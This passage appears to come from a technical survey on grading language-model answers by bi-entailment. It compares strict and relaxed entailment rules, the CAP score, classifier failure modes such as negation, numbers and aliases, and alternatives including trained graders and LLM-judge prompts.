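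Setting a threshold requires labelled examples, and a threshold tuned for one classifier does not carry over to another. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (2022) tuned thresholds for a one-way test of whether a deduced statement entails a goal. The best value was 0.92 for a general-purpose DeBERTa model and 0.81 for one trained further on examples from the task. Despite the lower threshold, 96% of the pairs that the further-trained model accepted were real entailments, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model. However, it found fewer of the real entailments (66% compared with 80%).

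### Several accepted references

When a dataset lists several references, the grader should test the model's answer against each one separately, not against all of them combined. In another example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question is which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to, and the stored reference is "Industrial or heavy civil or heavy engineering". The model's answer, "the industrial sector", entails this combined reference, because a statement entails any "or" statement that includes it. But the combined reference does not entail the answer, since the sector could also be heavy civil or heavy engineering. The strict rule would therefore reject the answer, even though it would accept the same answer against "industrial" alone.

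The strict rule normally requires both entailments to involve the same reference, which can be too demanding. Suppose the accepted answers to the Moon question are "20 July 1969" and "1969", and the model's answer is "July 1969". The full date entails this answer, which in turn entails the year, but the answer is equivalent to neither. If both references are true and detailed enough, the answer must be true because the full date entails it, and detailed enough because it entails the year. A grader could therefore use a different reference for each direction without weakening the argument for bi-entailment. This would be riskier if the references answered different readings of an ambiguous question, because the answer might then be true on one reading and detailed enough only on another.

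More references also give the classifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it had a 1% chance of doing so in each comparison, and the errors were independent, a wrong answer checked against ten references would pass 9.6% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since alternative references are often nearly identical.

### Prompting a language model instead

A general-purpose language model can replace the classifier. Farquhar and colleagues give it the question and two possible answers, ask whether the first semantically entails the second, and request one of the three usual labels. They then ask again with the answers swapped. They chose GPT-3.5 for their main question-answering experiments because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Because the prompt includes the question, the answers don't have to be turned into statements. Echarghaoui and colleagues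 do the same with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and include the puzzle as context.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* adds worked examples to the prompt for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one, the question is whom Simple Simon met on the way to the fair in the nursery rhyme. The first answer is a pie-man, and the second is a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The example is labelled neutral, which shows the model that a longer list does not follow from a shorter one.

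Small changes to the prompt can change the rule. *VISTA* (2026) asks for "Yes" or "No" and requires "Yes" in both directions, which looks like the strict rule, but its prompt also tells the model to ignore differences in level of detail and compare only the core claims. The Darwin answer would probably pass, and some vague answers might too. A yes/no reply also merges neutral with contradiction, so a grader that uses one cannot apply the relaxed rule, which treats the two differently.

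The label also depends on how a program reads the model's reply. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini and counts a reply as entailment if it contains the word "entailment". This works when the model replies with a single label, but "There is no entailment" would also count as entailment.

When a language model serves as the entailment model, the grader still checks entailment separately in each direction and combines the two results by a fixed rule. An LLM judge instead determines in a single call whether the answer is correct or matches the reference.

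### Number of model calls

Checking one answer against one reference takes two runs of the entailment model, and checking it against k references takes up to 2k. *COIN* samples 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, so with one reference each, grading one answer per question takes 4,000 runs. With ten references per question, it would take up to 40,000.

Under the strict rule, a grader can skip the second run whenever the first does not return entailment. If the first run returned entailment for 40% of 2,000 answers, the total would fall from 4,000 runs to 2,800. The relaxed rule saves fewer runs, because only a contradiction decides the label after one run. With several references, the grader can stop at the first match. It can also reuse stored verdicts, as *Propaganda AI* does, which helps when several models give the same short answer to a question. Rewriting answers as statements adds one model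 call per answer if a language model does it.

Grading usually accounts for a small share of the entailment model's runs when the same study also computes semantic entropy. Comparing every pair among ten sampled answers, as *VISTA*'s algorithm would, takes 90 runs, and the correctness label adds two more.

A prompted 70-billion-parameter model needs far more computation than DeBERTa-large. A smaller classifier costs less to run but makes mistakes. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

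## Where bi-entailment gives the wrong label

A grader that uses bi-entailment can make two kinds of error. A *definition error* is a wrong label that even a perfect judge of entailment would give. A *classifier error* is a wrong label caused by a mistake in the entailment model's judgment. If the reference for the date of the first Moon landing is "1969", rejecting "1969, on Apollo 11" is a definition error, because the answer is correct but the reference doesn't entail the added detail. Rejecting "twenty" when the reference is "20" is a classifier error, because the two mean the same.

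A better entailment model removes only classifier errors. It can even turn some correct labels into wrong ones, because a classifier error sometimes cancels out an error in the bi-entailment criterion itself. For example, if a model misses the words "on Apollo 11", the test accepts a correct answer that it would reject with a more accurate model.

### What a perfect judge would say

Yotkova and colleagues had a language model write answers of eight classes for a benchmark. Their instructions settle the entailment relation for most classes, which makes it possible to work out where the definition errs. A "partial" answer could contain only some of the reference's information, and an "alternative-correct" answer had to be true without entailment in either direction. They call a correct answer "overinclusive-valid" if it adds something true and "overinclusive-invalid" if it adds something false.

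The table gives a perfect judge's verdicts for the question "Name two planets larger than Earth", with the reference "Jupiter and Saturn".

| Class | Model's answer | Reference first | Answer first | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Jupiter and Saturn | entailment | entailment | accept | accept |
| Equivalent | Saturn and Jupiter | entailment | entailment | accept | accept |
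| Alternative-correct | Uranus and Neptune | neutral | neutral | reject | reject |
| True addition | Jupiter and Saturn, which both have rings | neutral | entailment | reject | accept |
| Partial | Jupiter | entailment | neutral | reject | accept |
| False addition | Jupiter and Saturn, which both have solid surfaces | neutral | entailment | reject | accept |
| Invalid | Mars and Venus | neutral | neutral | reject | reject |
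| Contradictory | No planet is larger than Earth | contradiction | contradiction | reject | reject |

The strict rule accepts no wrong answers here, as expected when the reference is true and complete. The errors that come from its definition are all false rejections. It rejects "Uranus and Neptune", which is as good as the reference, and the answer with the true remark about rings.

Rejecting the partial answer is right here, since the question asks for two planets. Li and colleagues collected harder cases from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One clue asked what type of fibre-optic instrument a surgeon might use to look inside a patient. The expected response was "laparoscope", and a contestant said "endoscope". A laparoscope is one kind of endoscope, so the reference entails the contestant's answer but not the other way round. The show ruled the response wrong but later reversed the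 decision. By the final ruling, the strict rule would wrongly reject "endoscope".

Another clue was about a capital on which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote an entry in the nineteenth century. The expected response was "Moscow", but the show's experts eventually accepted "Saint Petersburg" too. Neither name entails the other, so both the strict and the relaxed rule would reject the contestant's answer.

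The relaxed rule accepts the true remark about rings, but it also accepts the false one about solid surfaces. No rule based only on the two verdicts can separate these answers, because both get the same verdicts. Nor can such a rule separate "Uranus and Neptune" from "Mars and Venus", which are both neutral to the reference in both directions, although only one is right. To tell such answers apart, a grader needs facts that the reference does not contain.

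Rounded numbers cause a similar problem. Suppose the reference gives Kilimanjaro's height as 5,895 metres. "About 5,900 metres" follows from the reference but does not imply it, so the strict rule rejects a rounding that most readers would accept. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, handles rounding by writing the allowed range into the reference for an LLM judge. This does not work with bi-entailment. If the reference were "between 5,836 and 5,954 metres", even "5,895 metres" would fail, because a range does not entail any single height within it.

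### When to reject extra detail

The reference gives the grader no way to tell true additions from false ones, so rejecting a correct answer for a true addition is less harsh than it seems. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a model that, when asked for the capital of Australia, correctly named Canberra in several samples but added a wrong region, invented history or made-up statistics. Bi-entailment between these answers correctly failed.

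The aim there was to measure whether the samples agreed on the capital, so the paper switched to extracting a short answer from each response and comparing only those answers. A grader could do the same, but the label would then show only that the model named the right capital, and a response full of invented statistics about Canberra would pass. That may be acceptable in a test of geographical knowledge, but it is a poor way to grade medical answers if patients will act on everything in them.

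The best policy depends on how often additions are false and how much harm a false acceptance does. Let f be the share of answers with extra detail whose addition is false. Rejecting all of these answers gives false rejections in a share 1 − f of cases, and accepting them all gives false acceptances in a share f. If a false acceptance is c times as harmful as a false rejection, rejecting is better when

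c × f > 1 − f.

Yotkova and colleagues had people label GPT-4o's answers to 1,000 exam questions. Of those answers, 213 added something true and only 6 added something false. At that rate, rejecting every answer with an addition is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 35 times as harmful as a false rejection. But the prompt asked for concise answers of at most three sentences, which left little room for making things up. A model that writes at length, as in the Canberra example, could have a much higher f.

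Under the trivia rules that Li and colleagues adapted, extra information is acceptable if it does not contradict the question or the answer, but an inaccurate description makes the whole answer wrong. To apply these rules, a judge has to know or look up whether the extra information is true, because comparing the answer with the reference is not enough to tell.

Some answers add only information that is already in the question. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is which New Jersey county is home to an aviation museum, the reference is "Bergen", and the model's answer is "Bergen county, New Jersey". When written as full statements, both answers place the museum in Bergen County, New Jersey, so a perfect judge would accept the model's answer. A classifier that is given only the bare answers might reject it.

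### How CAP scores the eight classes

The score that Yotkova and colleagues use instead of a yes/no label is called Context-Aware Precision (CAP). After rewriting both answers as statements, it gives each direction the score

D = p(entailment) + λ × p(neutral),

and the two are combined as

CAP = α × D(reference first) + (1 − α) × D(answer first).

The weights are λ = 0.30 and α = 0.85, so a neutral verdict earns some credit. Both were chosen by testing several combinations on 1,000 of the paper's examples.

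The full benchmark has 8,827 examples, built from multiple-choice exam questions from primary school to university level. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, with a separate instruction for each class, and the classes are roughly equal in size. Human annotators relabelled 1,638 examples, and their labels agreed well with the intended ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

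In the intended order, exact, equivalent and alternative-correct answers share first place, followed by answers with true additions, partial answers, answers with false additions, invalid answers and contradictory ones. On the 7,827 test examples, CAP's rank correlation with this order was 60.4, where 100 is perfect agreement. The next best measure, COMET, which comes from machine translation, reached 26.9, and ROUGE-L reached 16.7. When two answers had different ranks, CAP gave the better one a higher score 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for COMET.

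These figures show how well CAP follows an order its authors chose. The authors acknowledge that some users may prefer a different order for neighbouring classes, such as partial answers and answers with true additions.

The next table compares mean CAP scores, multiplied by 100, with a perfect judge's scores. The perfect-judge column applies the formula with the correct verdict always given a probability of 1. The other columns use human labels.

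| Class | Perfect judge | Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 91.2 | 98.9 |
| Equivalent | 100 | 86.8 | 78.8 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| Alternative-correct | 30 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| True addition | 40.5 | 49.9 | 40.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Partial | 89.5 | 78.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 | 46.9 |
| False addition | 40.5 | 38.5 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
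| Invalid | 0 or 30 | 14.6 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| Contradictory | 0 | 4.2 | 18.2 | 28.2 | 4.5 |

GPT-4o's correct answers with true additions average 40.3, almost the same as the 40.5 a perfect judge would give, and its alternative-correct answers average 31.6, against 30. These low scores come mainly from the definition of bi-entailment, so a better classifier would probably not raise them much. Its equivalent answers average 78.8 where a perfect judge would give 100, and this gap must come from the classifier or from the step that rewrites answers as statements.

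A perfect judge would also rank partial answers above longer correct ones. The reference entails a partial answer, which earns full credit in the direction with the larger weight: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. It does not entail an answer with a true addition, which earns full credit only in the other direction: 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. In general, the partial answer leads by

(2α − 1) × (1 − λ),

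which is positive whenever α is above 0.5 and λ is below 1. On the benchmark, CAP scored the answer with a true addition above the partial answer in only 16.3% of pairs.

Setting α below 0.5 would reverse this order, but it would move both true and false additions above partial answers, because they produce the same verdicts. The intended order puts partial answers between true and false additions, and no choice of weights can produce it with a perfect judge. The real classifier did somewhat better, scoring true additions above false ones in 69.5% of pairs. Yotkova and colleagues attribute this to false additions raising the probability of contradiction.

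The problem with partial answers is smaller for real models' output. The benchmark's partial answers score 78.0 on average, but GPT-4o's score 35.6, slightly below its correct answers with true additions. The benchmark's partial answers had to be strict subsets of the reference, so the reference entails them. Partial answers from a real model probably differ from the reference in other ways too. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, partial answers still score higher than correct answers with true additions.

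Some errors arise before the classifier runs. Annotators checked 1,353 generated statements and judged 90.0% correct. But for questions with introductory sentences, 32.9% of the statements were unusable, often because they were just the question and answer joined together. Another 9.6% changed the meaning.

### Correct answers that the classifier rejects

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* directly tested how entailment models treat correct answers in different forms. It used a language model's answers to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. One test compared short correct answers with long ones, and the mean score was 0.29. Another paired 1,000 correct sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris.", with the dataset's bare reference answers, such as "Paris", and the mean was 0.27.

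These are mean scores, not error rates. A mean of 0.29 could come from 29% of pairs scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, or from every pair scoring 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, the grader would reject 71% of the pairs in the first case and all of them in the second.

The means do set a minimum for the share of pairs rejected. If a grader requires a score of at least 0.5 in each direction, every pair that passes averages at least 0.5. The overall mean for pairs of unequal length is 0.291, so at most 58% of them can pass and at least 42% must fail. If the score for bare references is the same kind of average, at least 47% of the pairs with bare references fail.

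Not all of these failures are classifier errors, since some of the long answers add true details. The comparison with bare references is better evidence against the classifier, because most of the extra words in "The capital of France is Paris." only repeat the question, though some sentences in that comparison may also add details. The scores are probably low because the classifier was trained on complete sentences.

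Including the question in the input can lower entailment probabilities, even for nearly identical answers. This happened in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, which used a "Question: … Answer: …" template with a general-purpose classifier trained on MNLI. The problem went away when the project stopped using the template. *Revisiting NLI* got better results with a similar template, but its classifier had been trained on 33 datasets. A template that works with one classifier may therefore cause false rejections with another.

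Missing context can also cause false rejections. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The classifier returned neutral because the sentence alone does not show what "it" refers to. Neutral was the right label for that input, but the input should have included the preceding text, which names the language. When the researchers added the question and context, the input often exceeded the classifier's 512-token limit.

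*Revisiting NLI* comes closer to giving an error rate. Five language models answered 600 questions each, and three people judged whether each of the 3,000 answers matched the reference. A one-way entailment score, from answer to reference, matched the majority judgment on 83.6% of the answers. The paper's agreement statistics imply that about 14% of all answers were wrongly rejected and about 3% were wrongly accepted. By that estimate, the classifier rejected nearly one in five of the answers that people accepted.

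The test required only that the answer entail the reference, so extra detail cannot explain these rejections. Some of the rejected answers may have been vaguer than the reference, though people accepted them. Others were probably rejected through classifier error, since the paper notes that the classifier can miss an exact fact inside a long answer. Adding a check for whether the reference appears word for word in the answer raised agreement to 84.5%.

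Under the strict rule, the second run can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. Suppose a classifier recognises a true entailment 90% of the time, and its errors in the two directions are independent. It then recognises both entailments 81% of the time, so false rejections rise from 10% to 19%. If it also has a 10% chance of wrongly finding entailment in each direction, false acceptances fall from 10% to 1%. They fall less when the same feature of the texts misleads the classifier in both runs.

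### Word overlap and negation

Shared words can mislead a classifier in both directions. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that models trained on MNLI tend to associate overlapping words with entailment. In one of its examples, "The judge advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge". The two sentences contain the same words, so a classifier that relies on overlap will find entailment in both directions, and even the strict rule will accept a wrong answer.

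HANS is a dataset designed to expose this weakness. As *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains, it targets three shortcuts. A model may predict entailment because

- all the words of the second text appear in the first (lexical overlap);
- the second text appears in the first as an unbroken run of words (subsequence);
- the second text is a complete grammatical unit within the first (constituent).

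*UNMASK* (2026) tested BERT, an older model of the same general type as DeBERTa, on HANS. After ordinary training, BERT predicted entailment for nearly every pair, so it was right on more than 97% of the pairs with entailment but only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the pairs without it in these three groups. Among the training methods that kept accuracy on pairs with entailment this high, the best raised the three lower figures to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. Pairs in HANS are deliberately misleading, so error rates on ordinary answers should be much lower. DeBERTa may also do better than BERT.

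The strict rule can prevent some errors when one text contains the other. Suppose the question is "Who resigned?", the reference is "the governor", and the model wrongly answers "the senator who defeated the governor". The statement "The senator who defeated the governor resigned" contains the words "the governor resigned", so the classifier may wrongly label the answer as entailing the reference. In the other direction, the reference statement lacks some of the answer's words, so word overlap does not suggest entailment. The strict rule would then reject the answer, but the relaxed rule would accept it if the second label was neutral.

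Bi-entailment can also accept a wrong answer because its meaning is close to that of the correct one. Li and colleagues found that two learned measures of answer similarity failed to distinguish pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right". These measures do not test entailment, but they use encoders from the same family as many entailment models.

Negation can cause both false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose the reference is "The bill did not pass". A classifier that ignores "not" accepts the wrong answer "The bill passed", while one that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction rejects the correct answer "The bill failed".

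*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports results for BERT-large on entailment pairs in which one or both main verbs are negated. The pairs come from three standard datasets:

| Source of the pairs | Accuracy of BERT-large | Best result after further training |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 53.4% | 78.9% |
| SNLI | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| MNLI | 67.5% | 67.9% |

RTE has only two labels, so 53.4% accuracy is barely better than guessing, whereas SNLI and MNLI have three. The further training helped a great deal on RTE but hardly at all on SNLI and MNLI. These accuracy figures do not separate false acceptances from false rejections, and they may overstate the problem for trivia questions, where few answers contain a negation.

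*Anchor and Check* gives some idea of how often the model wrongly accepts ordinary short answers. The 8% of merges that its audit found clearly wrong came from answers to trivia questions and search queries. This figure is a share of the pairs the model accepted. Calculating the share of wrong pairs that it accepted would also require knowing how many wrong pairs it rejected.

### Numbers, units and names

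*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) observes that entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which is a false rejection. The models also often match different dates that are close together, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988", which is a false acceptance. The paper does not give error rates for these cases.

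Its remedy is to convert number words to digits and dates to a standard year-month-day format before comparing them. If the reference gives only a year, it also accepts any date within that year. "20 July 1969" is then correct when the reference is "1969". But the wrong date "14 April 1912" for the sinking of the Titanic would also pass if the reference were "1912".

Bi-entailment may give the wrong label when the answer and the reference use different units, because comparing them takes arithmetic. If the reference is "1.2 m", a grader should accept "120 cm" and reject "110 cm". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested language models on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. The models were less accurate when the two quantities were close, and their choices fitted rough cues about the numbers and units better than exact conversion.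 The paper did not test entailment classifiers, but its results suggest that a grader that prompts a language model could reject correct conversions and accept wrong ones. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) also found that language models' answers can change with the way a quantity is written. For simple measurements, a program that converts the units first avoids the problem.

When an answer and its reference use different names for the same thing, the cause of a false rejection can be hard to identify. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" as two names for the same team. A classifier that does not connect the names will probably reject one when the other is the reference. This is the classifier's error only if the connection counts as shared background knowledge. Otherwise, even a perfect judge would reject the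 pair, and the solution is to add the other name as a second reference.

The opposite problem occurs when one name could refer to two people. "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle Obama, as the same paper points out. Suppose the question is which Obama wrote the memoir *Becoming*, the reference is "Michelle Obama", and the model answers only "Obama". A classifier that matches the surname falsely accepts this answer, which doesn't identify which of them wrote it.

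A prompted language model does not always judge whether two answers mean the same thing better than a small classifier does, though it may recognize more names. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used both to group answers by two-way entailment and compared the results with a person's groups. The language model's groups were closer to the person's on some measures, and the classifier's were closer on others.

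## Other rules for accepting an answer

Bi-entailment rejects every answer whose content differs from the reference, even when the difference is an improvement. Other grading rules accept some of these answers. They differ in which ones they accept, the resources they need, and how often their results match human judgments.

### Answers at least as good as the reference

Bulian and colleagues define a relation that they call answer equivalence. Given the question and the passage that the answers come from, a candidate can replace the reference if

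- it contains at least as much relevant information as the reference, and
- it adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous detail.

Unlike bi-entailment, this relation is asymmetric. Suppose the question is what a Turing machine emulates. "A very robust and flexible simplification of a computer" can replace the reference "a computer", but replacing the longer answer with the shorter one would lose information. A candidate answer can also improve on the reference by leaving out something irrelevant or misleading.

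The first condition requires the answer to entail whatever in the reference matters to the question. The second replaces the reverse entailment. Under it, "1969, on Apollo 11" is acceptable as the date of the first Moon landing and "1969, on Apollo 12" is not, but to tell them apart the judge must be able to find out which mission landed first. Bulian and colleagues' raters could check additions against the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer.

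The raters first judged whether the candidate was a completely different answer. If it was not, they judged whether it would give someone asking the question at least the same information, without misleading or superfluous additions. If they said yes, the pair counted as equivalent. Bulian and colleagues collected these ratings for 8,565 pairs from SQuAD's development questions and 9,090 from its training questions, excluding exact matches.

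The raters judged 55% of these non-identical pairs equivalent overall, and 69.9% of those from the training questions. For the 8,565 development pairs, the rate must have been about 45%, because exact match rejects all of them and agreed with the raters on 54.5%. In both sets, exact match rejected many answers that people would accept.

Among the 2,503 development pairs with more than one rating, two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Nearly all the answers in these pairs came from one model. The agreement rate is a rough ceiling for automatic graders on this data, since a grader can hardly match people much better than they match each other.

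### Entailment in one direction

The errors a one-way rule allows depend on which text is the premise. The rule allows false additions when the premise is the model's answer, as in Lee and colleagues' rule and *Revisiting NLI*, and vague answers when the premise is the reference.

Yao and Barbosa accept an answer if it entails the reference answer or the reference answer entails it. They tested this rule on answers that five question-answering systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, using GPT-3.5 both to rewrite the answers as statements and to judge entailment.

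| Relation between answer and reference | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 10,061 (67%) | 7,890 (81%) |
| Only the answer entails the reference | 514 (3%) | 168 (2%) |
| Only the reference entails the answer | 1,000 (7%) | 460 (5%) |
| Neither entails the other | 3,470 (23%) | 1,172 (12%) |

A rule that requires entailment in both directions and a rule that accepts it in either direction would disagree about the two middle rows, which make up 10.1% of the answers to Natural Questions and 6.5% of those to TriviaQA.

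On Natural Questions, the either-way rule agreed with human labels on 88.1% to 92.5% of answers, depending on which system had written them. Word matching agreed on 80.3% to 89.7%, and a second person on 95.5% to 96.8%. The gap between the rule and word matching was smaller on TriviaQA, where the rule agreed on 92.5% to 95.3% and word matching on 89.8% to 94.7%. These figures were obtained with GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced. When Yao and Barbosa instead used DeBERTa as the entailment model and a small Llama model to write the statements, the rule's agreement on Natural Questions fell to between 82.0% and 88.5%.

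They also tried a one-way version with the answer as the premise, which rejects the vaguer answers in the third row. Agreement changed by less than one percentage point on Natural Questions and fell by up to two points on TriviaQA. The people who labelled this data were told to accept answers at any level of detail, so the comparison favours permissive rules. Labellers with stricter instructions might have agreed more with the one-way version.

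Instead of simply accepting a vaguer answer, Yao and Barbosa can give it partial credit according to the *inference gap*, the amount of reasoning needed to get from the reference to the answer. GPT-3.5 writes out the steps and marks any outside fact or assumption. For the question about where *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, it gets from "Oak Island" to "Nova Scotia, Canada" as follows:

1. The programme is filmed on Oak Island (the reference).
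2. Oak Island is in Nova Scotia, Canada (an outside fact).
3. The programme is therefore filmed in Nova Scotia, Canada.

One of their scoring schemes subtracts 10 points per step, 3 per outside fact and 5 per assumption, so this answer scores −33 if all three steps count. Another has GPT-3.5 rate the difficulty of the inference on a five-point scale. They also propose bonus credit for answers more informative than the reference.

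The partial marks predicted human acceptance with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for token F1. But GPT-3.5 reached 0.88 when it scored answers without writing out any steps, so most of the improvement came from using a language model at all.

It is not always clear which rule a paper used. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The main text counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.3, while the appendix requires an entailment probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film answered "The Gangster" when the reference was "The Kentuckian". The titles share one of their two words, so ROUGE-L is 0.5 unless the scoring script first deletes "the". The ROUGE-L rule could accept this answer, but the entailment rule should reject it.

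### Similarity scores with a cutoff

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a word or a text, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. BERTScore compares two texts by matching each word in one with the word in the other that has the most similar embedding. It then combines the similarities into a precision, a recall and an F1 score. A grader accepts the answer if the score is above a cutoff.

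This method needs labelled pairs only to choose the cutoff, and it can recognise some synonyms that word matching misses. But its F1 score is the same whichever text comes first, so it cannot distinguish an answer that is too vague from one that is too detailed.

BERTScore has often done worse than counting shared words. With a cutoff tuned on training data, it agreed with Bulian and colleagues' raters on 70.9% of test pairs, compared with 82.9% for token F1. On Natural Questions, Yao and Barbosa report agreement of 67.5% to 76.0%, lower than word matching for all five systems. On Yotkova and colleagues' benchmark, BERTScore gave the better of two answers the higher score 56.2% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. It scored answers with true additions above answers with false additions in only 30.9% of pairs.

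A badly chosen cutoff can make such a measure look even worse than it is. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested BLEURT, a similarity measure trained on human ratings, with a default cutoff of 0.5. It correctly labeled only 23.5% of answers to CoQA's conversational questions. The base and large versions of BLEURT had almost identical accuracy on all 15 tasks, which suggests that both rejected nearly every answer. A different cutoff would probably have helped. Bulian and colleagues, who used a newer version of BLEURT on their own data, measured 73.0% accuracy.

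### Small trained graders

Another approach is to train a classifier on answers that people have accepted or rejected. The classifier learns the labellers' rule directly instead of inferring correctness from entailment.

Bulian and colleagues trained BERT on their 9,090 rated pairs from SQuAD's training questions. The resulting grader, BEM, agreed with the raters on 89.7% of test pairs, close to the 92% agreement between raters. A symmetric version of BEM agreed on 84.6%. The drop is evidence that a grader that treats both answers alike matches people's judgments less well when they accept improvements on the reference, although part of the drop follows from the asymmetric definition the raters were given.

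BEM was trained on answers that models had copied from a passage. In a small experiment with models that write their own answers, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepted more specific answers, such as a fuller name or a more precise date. They warn that the added details may be false. A one-way rule with the answer as the premise has much the same weakness.

PEDANTS, a grader built by Li and colleagues, needs even less computation. It uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. One classifier predicts the type of question ("who", "when" and so on), and another predicts which of seven rules adapted from trivia competitions applies. The final classifier combines these predictions with the words in the texts and the amount of word overlap. It can therefore learn to require a close match for dates while accepting "Joseph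 Biden" for "Joe Biden". GPT-4 generated much of the training data. Because PEDANTS relies on words and not on a neural network's representation of meaning, it is probably less reliable on correct answers in unfamiliar wording.

Li and colleagues also hired people to label 42,090 answers under the trivia rules. Where two people labelled the same answer, their agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Bulian and colleagues' raters reached 0.84. Agreement may have been lower for Li and colleagues because their data have a wider range of questions and include biomedical passages and web searches.

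Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a larger classifier, with 210 million parameters, on about a million examples. Each example contained a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, which the language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 had labeled for correctness. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time. On a laptop processor, the classifier grades an answer in about 0.2 seconds.

The next table gives the percentage of labels that match Nemotron's on four reading tasks. ROUGE-L is the baseline, and the last two columns show LLM judges about 60 to 70 times the size of the trained grader.

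| Dataset | Used to train the grader | ROUGE-L | Trained grader | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | yes | 75.6 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| SQuAD-v2 | yes | 72.3 | 89.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| CoQA | no | 67.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| DROP | no | 77.0 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 92.5 |

The trained grader outperformed both judges on the two datasets it had trained on, but Gemma outperformed it on the other two. Nemotron labelled both the training and the test answers, so the grader could have learned Nemotron's labelling tendencies along with the task. Nemotron's labels were mostly sound, agreeing with human ones 97.5% of the time.

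When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained the grader without the question, its accuracy on these reading tasks fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. Bulian and colleagues saw a smaller effect on one model's answers, where adding the question raised BEM's accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%.

### What LLM judges accept

An LLM judge applies the rule set by its prompt, and prompts differ in what they accept. The prompt for *SimpleQA Verified* tells the judge to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it fully contains the important information in the reference and does not contradict it. The judge must ignore anything beyond the direct answer, unless it contradicts the reference.

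The answer must entail the part of the reference that the question asks for, but the reference need not entail the answer. This is close to one-way entailment with the answer as the premise. If the reference is "1969", the answer "1969, on Apollo 12" would count as correct, because the false claim about the mission does not contradict the reference.

The prompt departs from plain one-way entailment in several places:

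- If the reference contains more than the question asks for, the answer can leave out the rest. The reference for one question about a television episode is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding", and either the number or the title is enough.
- A name with a typing error is acceptable if it is clearly the same name.
- An extra item can spoil a list. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, although it contains both names in the reference.
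- A hedged answer is correct if it eventually settles on the right candidate. An answer that offers several candidates without choosing one is not attempted.

Vague answers can also count as "not attempted". If the reference is 120,000 citations, "more than 50k" gets that grade because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Grading answers only as correct or incorrect loses this distinction.

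*SimpleQA Verified* looked for weak points in an earlier version of this prompt by having a judge grade each answer ten times with high randomness, then manually reviewing the answers whose grades varied most. Many of these answers contained correct extra information, approximate numbers or partial refusals. One named the right governor of Assam but also gave his full term of office. The revised prompt explains how to grade such answers.

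*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) still uses the *SimpleQA Verified* instructions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. *Cortex* (2026) grades answers to the original SimpleQA benchmark with a much shorter prompt, which marks an answer incorrect if it is incomplete or "adds a false claim". The answer "1969, on Apollo 12" would now fail, provided the judge learned the correct mission in training. Papers that report results on closely related benchmarks can therefore define a correct answer differently.

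*Return or Revise?* (2026) comes close to the strict rule without running an entailment model. It prompts a judge to decide whether the answer is semantically equivalent to one of the accepted answers, allowing aliases and different date formats but giving no credit for "broader or narrower answers, or unsupported elaborations". If the accepted answer is "1969", both "in the 1960s" and "1969, on Apollo 11" should fail. An answer the judge calls ambiguous also counts as incorrect.

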